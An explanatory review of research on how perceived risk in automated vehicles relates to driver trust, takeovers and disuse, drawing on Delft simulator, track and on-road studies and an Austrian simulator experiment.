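# How perceived risk in automated vehicles erodes trust and leads people to take over or stop using the automation

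## What perceived risk, trust and takeover mean

Automated vehicles steer, accelerate and brake for part or all of a journey, and in most of them the person in the driving seat can take back control. People often do so without a prompt from the vehicle, and some eventually stop using the automation. A common explanation is that when a moment on the road feels dangerous, drivers trust the automation less and take over, and after repeated takeovers they give it up. This is plausible but hard to test as it stands, because in everyday speech people hardly distinguish feeling unsafe from not trusting the car.

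Suppose the automation is driving on a motorway and a car from the slip road merges into the lane 20 metres ahead, travelling 5 metres per second slower. The automation will probably brake, but for a second or so the driver cannot tell whether it has detected the other car, and must decide whether to brake first. *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, by He, Stapel and colleagues, reports a simulator study in which 25 people experienced merging and hard-braking events like this. They rated perceived risk and trust separately after each event, which makes sense only if the two can differ.

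### Perceived risk and fear

Perceived risk is how dangerous a situation feels to the occupant at that moment, whatever the actual chance of a crash. Engineers use the word "risk" differently. The machine-safety standard ISO 12100, cited in *How Can I Trust You*, an article on risk and automation failures, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a literature review, Naiseh, Clark and colleagues (2024) describe public judgements of risk as intuitive, and as shifting with familiarity, the sense of being in control and how catastrophic the outcome could be. Such a judgement can set off emotions such as fear, worry and anger. But a driver may judge a merge risky and stay calm, while another may be afraid for the whole trip without any one event to point to. Surveys of public fear of automated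 vehicles mostly measure this more general fear.

Time to collision and looming are two physical quantities that help describe the merge. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, so a 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives 4 seconds. Looming is the inverse, here 0.25 per second, and gets its name because the driver sees the image of the car ahead grow at roughly that proportional rate. If neither vehicle changes speed, two seconds later the gap is 10 metres, time to collision is 2 seconds and looming has doubled to 0.5 per second. During such an approach, time to collision falls steadily, while looming rises slowly at first and then very fast.

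Looming and time to collision don't capture everything that feels dangerous. If a car cuts in 5 metres ahead at the same speed as the driver's own, there is no looming and no finite time to collision, but few drivers would be comfortable behind it. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* therefore combines looming with the severity of a possible collision, imprecise control of the driver's own vehicle and uncertainty about what neighbouring vehicles will do.

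### Who watches the road and who can take control

The level of automation determines whether the driver should be watching the merging car. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Three of these levels matter for takeovers.

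At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise constantly because the system cannot recognise or respond to some events. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within the conditions its designers specified, such as slow motorway traffic. The person may look away but must respond to a takeover request, which is a signal from the vehicle to resume control. They must also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, even without a request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, if necessary by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, and the occupant is a passenger.

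Under the SAE standard, a driver must watch the road at Level 2 but not at Level 3, though at both levels the system disengages immediately when the driver wants it to. A Level 4 system may delay disengaging, and its designers may leave out the pedals and steering wheel. So in the merge, a Level 2 driver who brakes is doing the job of a supervisor, while a Level 3 driver is free to brake but had no duty to watch. A Level 4 passenger may feel the same alarm but have no brake pedal.

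People do not always know which of these positions they are in. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE levels, and found a gap between the clarity the levels offer and what those groups understand. They also concluded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to devise. Researchers get the levels wrong too. Naiseh and colleagues describe Level 3 drivers as having to stay alert just as at Levels 1 and 2, which the standard does not require. The levels also apply to features rather than cars. The same vehicle can offer Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next, so a finding about takeovers applies to whichever feature was on.

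In a takeover, the driver resumes control using the brake, steering wheel, accelerator or a button. The takeover is driver-initiated if no takeover request came before it. Disengagement means that the driver or the system switches the automation off on one occasion. A driver who brakes behind the merging car usually takes over and disengages the automation at the same time, but a system that can no longer detect the lane markings may switch itself off when the driver would have preferred to keep it on.

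Drivers can make two kinds of takeover error. A needless takeover is one in a situation the automation would have handled safely. A missed takeover occurs when the automation would not have handled the situation and the driver intervenes too late or not at all. Identifying either error requires knowing what the automation would have done, which a driver who brakes first in the merge cannot observe.

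### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose terms much of the later research uses, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be another person or, as in the merge, the automation. Both conditions are necessary because a driver who was certain the car would brake, or who had nothing to lose if it didn't, would not need to trust it.

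Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. They place it in a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance, which means leaving the automation in charge, is a behaviour in this sequence. Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention, or as the act of relying itself. The last definition would make it impossible to test whether low trust causes takeovers, because pressing the brake would count as distrust by definition.

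Perceived risk can rise even when dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust, is high. Perello March et al. (2023), in *How do drivers perceive risks during automated driving scenarios*, used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain while people experienced automated driving in suburban and urban traffic. Oxygen levels rose with the complexity of the traffic and with the risk that participants reported, most of all in a sudden hazardous event. Participants felt moderate risk as traffic built up, even though their dispositional trust was high. This is little evidence of whether they would trust a particular car in a particular situation, such as a merge, because a person can trust automated driving in general and still doubt how the car will handle the next few seconds.

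Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, so higher trust is not always better. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They add that trust can be more or less specific to a function or a moment. A driver with calibrated trust in a particular car might rely on it fully to keep in lane but very little to respond to cars that cut in. Many questionnaires produce a single trust score for "the car", which would average the two and hide the low trust that matters when another car merges from a slip road.

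### The loop between trust and reliance

Trust depends on experience, but it also affects what experience a person gets, which Lee and See describe as a closed loop. People tend to leave automation off when they distrust it, so they learn little about what it can do and their trust has no chance to grow. The problem is worst for automation that carries out actions, such as controlling a pump in a factory or, by the same reasoning, a car's brakes, because nobody can watch it act without relying on it. A small initial difference in trust can therefore widen. A driver who tries the system and sees it handle a dozen merges comes to trust it more, while a slightly warier driver keeps driving manually and stays wary.

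The loop can also lead to overtrust. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a driving-simulator study with eye tracking, found that participants with higher trust looked less at places that help with monitoring the situation, such as the speedometer and the central mirror. Drivers who look less at these places have fewer chances to notice a fault, so their trust may keep growing when it should not.

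In the studies that Lee and See reviewed, an automated system's worst behaviour affected trust more than its ordinary behaviour did, and a small fault with unpredictable results did more damage than a large but constant one. Trust also has some inertia, which mathematical models of trust try to capture. Most of this evidence comes from people running simulated industrial plants, where an operator who switches to manual control may stay there for a long time. A driver can brake for one merge and switch the automation back on half a minute later. A single takeover therefore does little to close the loop, which closes when the driver leaves the automation off.

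### Self-confidence, misuse and disuse

Taking over means relying on oneself instead of the automation, so low trust alone does not lead a person to do it. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, studied how operators responded to system faults and suggested that they choose between manual and automatic control based on their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the system by hand. In the simplest version of this rule, operators tend to take manual control when their self-confidence exceeds their trust, and to leave the automation on when the reverse is true.

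The rule has decent experimental support in the setting it came from. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant. In one, a model combining operators' trust and self-confidence over time with each person's standing bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in their use of the three automatic controllers. Those figures are high, but they are for the whole model rather than for trust alone. An operator in such a plant also has time to weigh the options, and it is less clear whether a driver with 4 seconds weighs them at all.

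The rule predicts that two drivers with identical trust in the automation will behave differently at the merge if only one of them has driven that slip road every day for ten years. Lee and See report a similar result from a study of a navigation aid, whose errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were sure of themselves, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be mistaken. In another experiment they describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was built from their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. A driver may therefore take over needlessly even when their opinion of the automation is accurate.

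Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined the usual terms for these outcomes. Use is voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly and miss failures. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. A single takeover in front of a merging car is therefore an instance of use. It is part of disuse only if it belongs to a lasting pattern of avoiding automation that would have been useful. Usefulness matters because an owner who gives up a system that brakes for shadows on their only road to work has not necessarily made a mistake.

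### Four links to test

With these terms apart, the chain breaks into four claims, each of which could be true or false on its own:

Risk to trust: a moment of high perceived risk lowers trust in the automation.

Trust to takeover: low trust prompts the driver to take over.

Risk to takeover: perceived risk prompts the driver to take over directly, whether or not trust has changed.

Takeover to disuse: repeated takeovers lead the driver to stop using the automation.

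Perceived risk may also lead people to take over directly, without first lowering their trust. The popular version of the chain omits this link, but it has theoretical support. Lee and See treat perceived risk as a separate influence on the intention to rely on automation, alongside trust, self-confidence and workload. The link also fits ordinary experience, since a passenger beside an excellent driver may stamp on an imaginary brake pedal without thinking any less of the driver.

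Many studies measure trust, count takeovers and find that takeovers are more common when trust is low. This correlation does not show whether low trust leads drivers to take over or perceived risk directly causes both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that trust has no effect on takeovers. Drivers meet 50 close merges and 50 wide ones, and they take over in 60% of the close merges and 10% of the wide ones, regardless of trust. Close merges also lower trust, so trust is low in 40 of the close merges but only 10 of the wide ones. Drivers then take over in 25 of the 50 low-trust merges (24 close, 1 wide) and 10 of the 50 high-trust merges (6 close, 4 wide). Takeovers are two and a half times as common when trust is low, even though trust does not affect them.

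The distinction affects which design changes would help. If perceived risk leads people to take over by lowering their trust, a display showing that the vehicle has detected the merging car might prevent a needless takeover without changing how the vehicle drives. If perceived risk prompts takeovers directly, the vehicle may have to brake earlier or leave a larger gap.

Separating the two links depends on the study's design as well as its sample size. An experimenter can keep the merge the same and vary trust, for instance by telling one group beforehand that the system handles merging cars well and another that it often does not. But the second group may also find the merge more frightening, in which case trust is affecting perceived risk rather than the reverse. A statistical comparison among moments of equal perceived risk helps if the risk ratings are good. If they are crude, some of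 the effect of risk will show up as an effect of trust. The order of measurement also matters, because people who rate their trust in the car just after braking hard may give a low rating partly because they braked.

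## The Delft experiments: what makes occupants feel at risk from second to second

Researchers have to measure perceived risk, preferably while the car is moving, before they can tell whether it lowers trust or prompts takeovers. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have tried this in simulators, on a test track, on public roads and online. They have asked people to rate danger aloud, by squeezing a sensor or by turning a knob, and have recorded their pupils, sweat, heartbeats and faces. Most of this work examines what raises perceived risk and whether trust falls as it rises. Less of it examines takeovers, but some of those results are hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which perceived risk lowers trust and lower trust leads people to take over.

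### Twenty events on a simulated motorway

In the simulator study by He and colleagues, 25 participants aged 24 to 76 supervised a Level 2 system on a motorway at 100 km/h. Sixteen had never used lane centring or adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The researchers left the simulator's motion platform off, so participants saw the car brake but did not feel it.

In nine of the ten events, a car came up a slip road, overtook the participant's car and merged 5, 15 or 25 metres ahead of it. The automation reacted only when the centre of the merging car crossed the lane marking, a delay the researchers considered typical of current systems. At that moment, the car in front of the merging car braked to 60 km/h at 2, 5 or 8 m/s², and the merging car had to brake behind it. The nine events covered every combination of gap and braking rate. In the tenth event, the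 car ahead braked hard and no car merged. Each participant experienced every event twice, in random order, at about one a minute.

After each event, the experimenter asked participants how dangerous it had been and how much they trusted the automation. Participants also squeezed a pressure sensor on the steering wheel throughout the drive, harder when they felt less safe. Averaged over participants, peak pressure had a correlation of 0.98 with the spoken danger rating, so the rating seems to be a fair record of the worst moment. Because participants were asked to base their trust rating on how the automation had just performed, the agreement between their trust and danger ratings is partly built into the question.

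### What the gap, the braking and the driver contribute

He and colleagues fitted separate equations to the danger ratings and the trust ratings, both on scales up to 10. They used 428 of the 500 sets of ratings, leaving out 12 outliers and three participants whose cars had almost touched the one ahead. The table converts their coefficients into changes that are easier to picture.

| Change | Perceived risk | Trust |
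|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap during the event halves | +1.7 | not in the equation |
| Peak looming rises by 0.1 per second | not in the equation | −0.6 |
| Braking ahead is 3 m/s² harder | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Driver has held a licence ten years longer | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Driver is a woman | +0.5 | no significant effect |
| Driver meets the same event a second time | no significant effect | +0.4 |

Events with a smaller gap tended to have higher peak looming, and the equations fitted almost as well when the researchers swapped one measure for the other. The first two rows therefore don't show that people judge danger by distance and trust by looming. The last two rows are better evidence that the danger and trust ratings measure different things, because meeting an event again raised trust in the car without making the event seem significantly less dangerous.

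In a near merge, where the other car pulled in 5 metres ahead and braked at 8 m/s², the smallest time headway (the time the participant's car would take to reach the point where the car ahead is now) was 0.14 seconds, or about 4 metres at 100 km/h. In a far merge, at 25 metres with the same braking, it was 0.80 seconds, or about 22 metres. The equation predicts that the same driver would rate the near merge 2.47 × ln(22/4), or about 4.2 points, riskier than the far one. If the car in the far merge brakes at only 2 m/s², the difference grows by another 1.2 points.

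Because the equation uses the logarithm of the gap, extra space reduces perceived risk most when the gap is small. Adding 4 metres to a 4-metre gap lowers perceived risk by 1.7 points, while adding 4 metres to a 22-metre gap lowers it by about 0.4.

These equations describe the average driver much better than a particular one. They explained about 94% of the variance in average perceived risk across the events and 86% in average trust, but only 49% in individual ratings of risk and 42% in individual ratings of trust. The thesis *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (He, 2024) concluded from this and later experiments that perceived risk is highly personal, and that models need to allow for this before they can predict what an individual will feel.

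The same difference appears in the relation between risk and trust. Averaged over participants, trust in the automation was lower after events rated as more dangerous, with a correlation of −0.92. Within individuals the correlation was −0.65, and it was statistically significant for 13 of the 25. Twelve participants rated their trust at 7 or higher after every event except the most severe merge. He and colleagues say they cannot tell whether perceived risk determines trust or the reverse.

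The drop in trust also did not last. On a separate questionnaire, average trust rose from 6.8 out of 10 before the drive to 7.9 after it, even though participants had sat through twenty events designed to be alarming. Only two people trusted the automation less afterward, and one of them reported a crash. This counts against the idea that frightening moments steadily reduce trust, at least over one drive in which the automation never fails. However, willingness to hand over control was 6.6 both before and after, so the extra trust did not lead to a greater intention to rely on the system.

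### Seven drivers who braked

Participants could override the automation with the brake or the accelerator, but not the steering wheel. Seven of the 25 braked in at least one event. These seven rated most types of event as more dangerous than the other 18 did, and trusted the automation less.

That comparison is between people, and a cautious person might brake more, feel more at risk and trust less without any of these causing the others. To look at single events, He and colleagues added a term to the two equations for how far the participant had pressed the brake. Harder braking was associated with higher perceived risk (p = 0.012), but its association with trust was not significant (p = 0.070). This slightly favours a direct link from risk to takeover, but the small difference between the p-values is weak evidence when so few people braked. Participants also gave their ratings after braking,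 which may have influenced the ratings.

The takeovers were not technically needed, because the researchers programmed no failures, but the cars came very close to each other. In three runs of the most severe merge, the participant's braking and simulated imprecision in the car's control brought the distance to the car ahead almost to zero. A Level 2 driver is also responsible for supervising the automation, and should brake when 4 metres behind another car. He et al. suggest that the lower trust of participants who braked may have been well calibrated.

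### The Driver's Risk Field

An equation for merges doesn't cover bends or parked vans, and it gives one number for a whole event. *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk* (Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that estimates risk at every moment from the road layout and the car's own movement. The model is based on an older idea in driving psychology, that perceived risk combines how bad an event would be with how likely the driver thinks it is.

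The Driver's Risk Field is the "how likely" part. The model assumes that the driver holds the steering wheel still, which gives a predicted path, and then spreads a field over the ground around that path:

risk estimate = sum over all points of (field height × cost of what lies there)

field height = a(s) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

a(s) = p × (s − v·t)²

σ = (m + k·|δ|) × s + c

Here s is the distance ahead along the predicted path, d is the distance sideways from it, v is the speed and δ is the steering angle. The look-ahead time t was 3 seconds in the track test. The remaining terms, p, m, k and c, are constants, with separate values of k for the inner and outer edges of the field. The field is highest just in front of the car and falls to zero where the car would be in 3 seconds. It gets wider further ahead, and wider still when the driver is turning, because people steer less precisely at larger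 steering angles.

Each point on the map gets a score for how bad it would be to drive there: 0 for the driver's own lane, 250 for the oncoming lane, 500 for ground off the road and 5,000 for a parked car. These scores and the field's height have no natural units, so only their relative values are meaningful.

Suppose a car is parked directly in the path, 20 metres ahead. At 10 m/s the field reaches 30 metres, and with p at 0.04 its height at the parked car is 0.04 × (20 − 30)² = 4. If the driver speeds up to 15 m/s, the field reaches 45 metres and the height at the same distance becomes 0.04 × (20 − 45)² = 25, about six times as much. A parked car slightly to one side of the path still counts, but less.

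Kolekar and colleagues tested this on a track in Japan with eight male Nissan test drivers. Each drove five laps manually and, on another day, sat behind the wheel of an automated Nissan Leaf for twelve. Nissan's safety committee required that drivers be able to take over at any time, which ruled out a hand-held or foot-operated rating device, so the researchers asked them to think aloud. They divided the track into nine sectors of bends, one with a van parked just outside the lane, and two intersections. If a driver voiced risk or took over in a sector, the researchers counted the whole sector as risky.

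In the bends, the share of risky sectors rose from almost none at the lowest estimates to almost all at the highest. An S-shaped curve fitted the averages very closely (r² = 0.98). The fit was looser for the van (r² = 0.59), where there were 95 passes to analyse, compared with 855 in the bends. The estimate stayed low in the sharpest bend because the car slowed down, but rose in a gentler one where the car ran close to the kerb. Several of the drivers' complaints were also about the kerb.

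The risk estimate never got high at intersections, but drivers sometimes said they felt at risk or took over there anyway. Kolekar and colleagues point out that the field includes only physical objects, so an empty intersection counts as a larger area of safe road. Human drivers slow down at an empty intersection because someone might come.

The test supports the field as a summary of what makes experienced drivers uneasy around stationary objects. It cannot show that perceived risk causes takeovers, because a takeover was one of the two ways a sector could count as risky. Most takeovers came with a spoken expression of risk, as one would expect if felt danger prompted them. But a driver who calmly corrected the car's line would also have been recorded as feeling at risk.

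### Filling in the curve between ratings

Squeezing a sensor gives a continuous record, but it is hard to do with thousands of people. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed 2,164 people videos of motorway events, cut into six-second clips. After each clip, viewers rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10. They gave 141,628 usable ratings of 105 events, which included merges, hard braking and lane changes.

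One number per clip leaves open how the risk rose and fell within it, and many curves could have the same peak. The researchers narrowed the choice by building each curve out of a few standard responses:

r(t) = b(t) + F(w₁k₁(t − τ₁), w₂k₂(t − τ₂), …)

rating of a clip ≈ highest value of r(t) during that clip

Each k is a response that rises fast and fades slowly, with a shape taken from the squeezes in the earlier simulator study. Each τ is the time of a scripted action, such as the other car starting to change lane or brake. The term b(t) is a baseline, and F combines overlapping responses, in most scenarios by taking roughly the largest. Only the baseline and the weights w are unknown, and a computer searches for the values that make the curve's peaks best match a viewer's ratings.

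He and colleagues tested the method on nine merges from the simulator study that they had not used to set the shapes. They reduced each squeeze record to three clip peaks, fixed its first and last values, and tried to recover the rest. The typical error was 0.29 on the ten-point scale, which is good, but the test used the same simulator participants and only merging events. Because the script fixes when each response starts, the curves also cannot show exactly when within a clip a viewer felt most at risk.

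The second-by-second estimates are more useful for distinguishing brief perceived risk from sustained perceived risk. Two clips had nearly the same inferred peak, 5.4 in one and 5.1 in the other. In the first, the automated car followed another closely throughout, and the average risk over the clip was also 5.4. In the second, a car ahead braked and recovered, and the average was 2.8. Judged by peak ratings alone, the clips look about equally risky, though a driver might well want a longer following distance in the first and brake in the second. The online viewers had no controls, so the study could not test this.

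Distance also mattered most in the merging videos. How far ahead the car pulled in affected the ratings much more than how hard it then braked (eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.17 for distance and 0.002 for braking). The braking figure is probably low partly because it includes ratings of clips that ended before the braking began.

The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the inferred curves from 36 measures of the vehicles' motion, and compared it with two simpler models on events not used in its training. One was the Driver's Risk Field. The other was the computational model that combines looming with uncertainty about other vehicles, which He describes as estimating the least braking and steering needed to avoid a possible collision. The network's average error was 0.51 points, against 1.62 for the collision-avoidance model and 2.12 for the risk field.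 The regular shapes that the researchers built into the curves may have helped the network. Even so, the risk field, which did well around kerbs and a parked van, does not seem to transfer easily to moving traffic.

He and colleagues also worked out which measures the network relied on. While risk was rising from a moderate level, closing speed, acceleration and the braking needed to avoid a crash accounted for 58% of its prediction, compared with 43% while risk was steady at that level. As risk fell, distance and the car's own speed became more important. Although this describes a network rather than a person, it suggests that braking in time may only partly reassure people, who may stay uneasy until the gap has opened again.

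### Trust in the car and trust in the situation

These results are much less orderly on a real road. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla around Delft and Rotterdam, partly by hand and partly with adaptive cruise control and steering support. Every 40 seconds the experimenter asked how much they trusted the situation and, when the automation was on, how much they trusted the automation.

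With the automation on, trust in the situation averaged 83.7% and trust in the automation 75.4%. Stapel and colleagues presume that the difference came from drivers' confidence in their own driving. If so, a driver can doubt the car and still feel safe because they expect to catch its mistakes, and low trust in the automation would be a poor guide to whether someone feels in danger.

Busy stretches of motorway lowered trust in the situation by about 3 percentage points compared with quiet ones, but had no significant effect on trust in the automation. This seems to conflict with the simulator study, where trust in the automation fell after a bad merge. The difference may be due to when participants were asked about their trust. In the simulator, they answered a question about the event right after it happened, whereas on the road they were asked on a fixed schedule, when little may have happened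 for half a minute. The road study is also inconsistent about the correlation between risk and trust after the drive, which is described as positive in the discussion and negative in the conclusions.

The drivers overruled the lane centring 3.1 times a minute, but this car's steering support needs constant help from the driver, gives way when the driver steers differently and resumes by itself. Drivers signalled risk during only 2.9% of these conflicts, and those who had more conflicts did not trust the automation significantly less afterwards. People also braked to disengage adaptive cruise control most often on a road with roundabouts, where the researchers had encouraged them not to use the automation. A count of takeovers on the road therefore includes many that have little to do with feeling at risk, and these do not seem to damage trust.

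The 2.9% figure is probably too low. Participants signalled risk by pressing a small sensor with the thumb, as in the simulator, but this time they were also driving. Half sometimes forgot to press it, half sometimes pressed it late, and only eight reported no difficulty.

Drivers may not have noticed some dangers at all. On quiet motorways, adaptive cruise control cut the number of times the car came within 0.8 seconds of the one ahead from about 81 an hour to 11. But drivers had signalled risk in only 3.2% of such moments, so they had little reason to trust the system more for reducing this hazard.

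### What the body gives away

Sensors might detect perceived risk that people forget to report. Stapel and colleagues recorded heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active. Skin conductance gave the clearest response. Averaged over many events, it rose when drivers signalled risk, when time to collision was short and when they braked hard. In individual events, however, the researchers could distinguish this rise from ordinary variation less than half the time. Heart rate rose only with hard braking, and pupils widened only with hard braking and when the car steered to avoid leaving its lane.

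The researchers also trained a neural network to detect single risk events from ten seconds of all three signals. It correctly labelled 59% of the events as risky and 64% of uneventful stretches as safe, compared with 50% of each by guessing. Late and forgotten presses mislabelled some of the training examples, which may partly explain the poor accuracy. Stapel and colleagues think it more likely that the signals are not specific enough, because effort and excitement can also change them.

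Physiological signals also track perceived risk imperfectly in simulators, though the problem is milder there. In the merging study by He and colleagues, average pupil size closely followed average perceived risk in the worst merges, but the correlation across single events was 0.03. Heart rate rose after an event, but it did not rise more when the event was worse. These signals can help researchers compare conditions over many people, but a car that used them to predict whether its driver was about to brake would be wrong much of the time.

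### A pedestrian, two driving styles and the question of fear

Facial expressions might be a more specific measure, since fear and effort should look different. van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, tested this with 32 people in a moving simulator. The car took a right-hand bend and stopped at a stop sign, in either a calm or a more dynamic style that the researchers had recorded from a real vehicle. On some runs a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Participants rated their comfort by turning a knob from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

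The dynamic style was less comfortable with or without a pedestrian. The pedestrian made no significant difference when the car drove calmly, but doubled the loss of comfort when it drove dynamically. Within each style the car approached and braked identically whether or not anyone was crossing, so the extra discomfort cannot have come from the motion. Van Elburg and colleagues attribute it to the consequences of failing to stop, which are much worse when someone is crossing. The Driver's Risk Field likewise combines the likelihood of an event with its consequences. Some participants also said that seeing the calm car brake in good time for the pedestrian increased their trust.

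The researchers then used facial recognition software to analyse participants' expressions in the most uncomfortable condition, the dynamic style with a pedestrian. Of the 24 participants the software could analyse, 15 kept a neutral expression throughout. Of the nine who reacted, eight looked happy, usually after the pedestrian had crossed, and four looked surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression and made up 0.19% of the software's total scores.

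Some participants may still have been afraid, because the software is relatively poor at recognising fear and often labels it as sadness or surprise. Some wore eye-tracking glasses that hid part of the face, and all participants knew they were in a simulator. But the researchers checked the videos by eye and found no obvious reactions that the software had missed. Skin conductance did differ between the two styles, but it predicted comfort less accurately than the car's acceleration alone, with an average error of 1.66 points compared with 1.33.

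"Perceived risk" is probably a better term than "fear" for what most of these studies measure, because it covers all of the participants' responses without implying that they were frightened. He and colleagues asked how dangerous an event had been, a question people can answer calmly. The comfort knob may partly have recorded a dislike of hard cornering. On the test track, Kolekar and colleagues counted 105 uses of words such as "close" and "near" in the comments they classed as risky, and 45 of words such as "scary", "dangerous" and "wrong". A test driver who remarks that the car is close to the kerb is judging its position, and may feel no more than mild annoyance.

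In the public-road study by Stapel and colleagues, two of the inexperienced drivers showed something closer to fear, which the researchers were not looking for. Both became noticeably anxious while entering the motorway, and the researchers had them drive manually before using the automation. Ratings of single merges would have detected this anxiety poorly, because it began before the automated part of the experiment.

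## An Austrian simulator experiment: higher risk, lower trust and more takeovers

Only seven of the 25 people in the Delft merging study ever braked, which is too few to show how takeovers change as a drive becomes more dangerous. *How Can I Trust You*, by Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), has better data. The Austrian researchers recorded trust, takeovers and gaze as 40 people went through a low-risk drive and a high-risk one. Trust was lower and takeovers were more common in the high-risk drive, and gaze also changed as the usual account predicts. The reason for these changes is less clear because the two drives differed in several ways.

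### Rain, swerves and money at stake

The participants were 19 to 52 years old and had little or no experience with automated driving. Each drive lasted about 15 minutes and covered the same 33 km of motorway. The simulated car had Level 3 automation that kept it in its lane at a set speed, and participants could watch YouTube on a tablet while it drove. The researchers told them that they remained responsible for safety, which sounds more like Level 2, but did not explain the system's limits.

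The low-risk drive took place in sunshine, with automation that worked reliably. For the high-risk drive, the researchers added heavy rain and poor visibility, and programmed the car to swerve slightly towards the lane marking four times. They also told participants that half of the advertised payment depended on their driving performance, although everyone got the full amount in the end.

Participants rated their trust in the system at that moment over an intercom eight times per drive, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The simulator counted how often they switched the automation off, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how they divided their gaze between the video and the driving.

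| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of gaze on the video | 42% | 27% |

All three differences are large and statistically significant, though the takeover comparison covers only 34 of the 40 drivers and the gaze comparison only 33. Drivers took over more than once on average even in the sunny drive, when the car made no errors and they trusted it a good deal. Some takeovers evidently have causes other than low trust, such as curiosity or boredom.

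Ebinger and colleagues conclude that "drivers respond appropriately to risk". This seems right for gaze, since people responsible for safety should watch the road more when the car starts to wander. It is less clear for takeovers, because the car never left its lane in the high-risk drive. Taking over because of a swerve was therefore unnecessary, though drivers could not have known that at the time.

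### A strong swerve and the minutes after it

In the third drive, the automation failed twice, each time swerving into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Both failures came early in the drive for half of the participants and late for the other half. This time there was no rain and no money at stake.

Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that was not significant. Ebinger and colleagues had expected early failures to reduce trust more, because a driver who has used a system for longer should understand it better and find a fault easier to explain. With 20 drivers in each group and widely varying reactions, the results are compatible with a late failure reducing trust by anywhere from about 12 percentage points less than an early one to about 19 points more. The "early" group had also already done half an hour of automated driving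 before the failure, although the researchers tried to offset this by telling the drivers that each drive used a different version of the system.

Earlier experiments outside driving had produced conflicting results on whether early or late failures reduce trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues suggest that this was because of how trust was measured. Late failures look worse in a questionnaire at the end of a session because people remember them more freshly. Adding up ratings made during the session makes early failures look worse, because the total then includes more of the ratings given while trust was recovering. Comparing the ratings just before and just after a failure avoids both problems.

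In the early-failure group, trust was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, kept rising over the next two ratings, and eventually recovered fully. Drivers also looked at the road more in the minute after the first failure, but this faded as quickly as it had appeared. The article gives no takeover counts for these drives, so it is unclear whether drivers stopped taking over as their trust returned.

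Earlier simulator research on motorway driving found that trust dipped and recovered in much the same way after a single malfunction that ended in a safe stop. But drivers who had learned beforehand what might cause the malfunction, and had practised with one, showed no significant loss of trust when it happened. This fits Ebinger and colleagues' explanation that a failure contradicts the driver's understanding of how the system works, so trust drops at once and returns only as the driver forms a new understanding that allows for the failure.

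The recovery of trust probably also depends on a stretch of driving without problems. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 50 people who sat through four simulated Level 3 drives of about five minutes each. In each drive, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. Before the session, 74% agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, but only 28% did afterwards. These drivers answered the final questionnaire soon after a fourth failure, whereas the Austrian drivers whose trust recovered still had most of a faultless drive ahead of them. The Delft participants, whose trust rose over twenty alarming events, never saw the automation fail.

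None of these experiments lasted more than a couple of hours, so they can say little about lasting avoidance of the automation.

### Was it the road or the car?

Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguish two sources of risk. Internal risk comes from uncertainty about the automation, such as whether its warnings are correct. External risk comes from uncertainty about the driving situation, such as fog. The high-risk drive in the Austrian experiment combined them. Rain is an external risk, but drifting towards the lane marking is an internal one, because it gives the driver new information about how well the car steers. A sensible driver would trust a drifting car less even in good weather.

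In the third drive, strong swerves in ordinary conditions cut trust by about a third. Average trust in the high-risk drive was also about a third lower than in the low-risk drive, so the swerves might explain most of that difference and the rain very little. The comparison is rough, because the swerves in the high-risk drive were much milder and the averages cover a whole drive.

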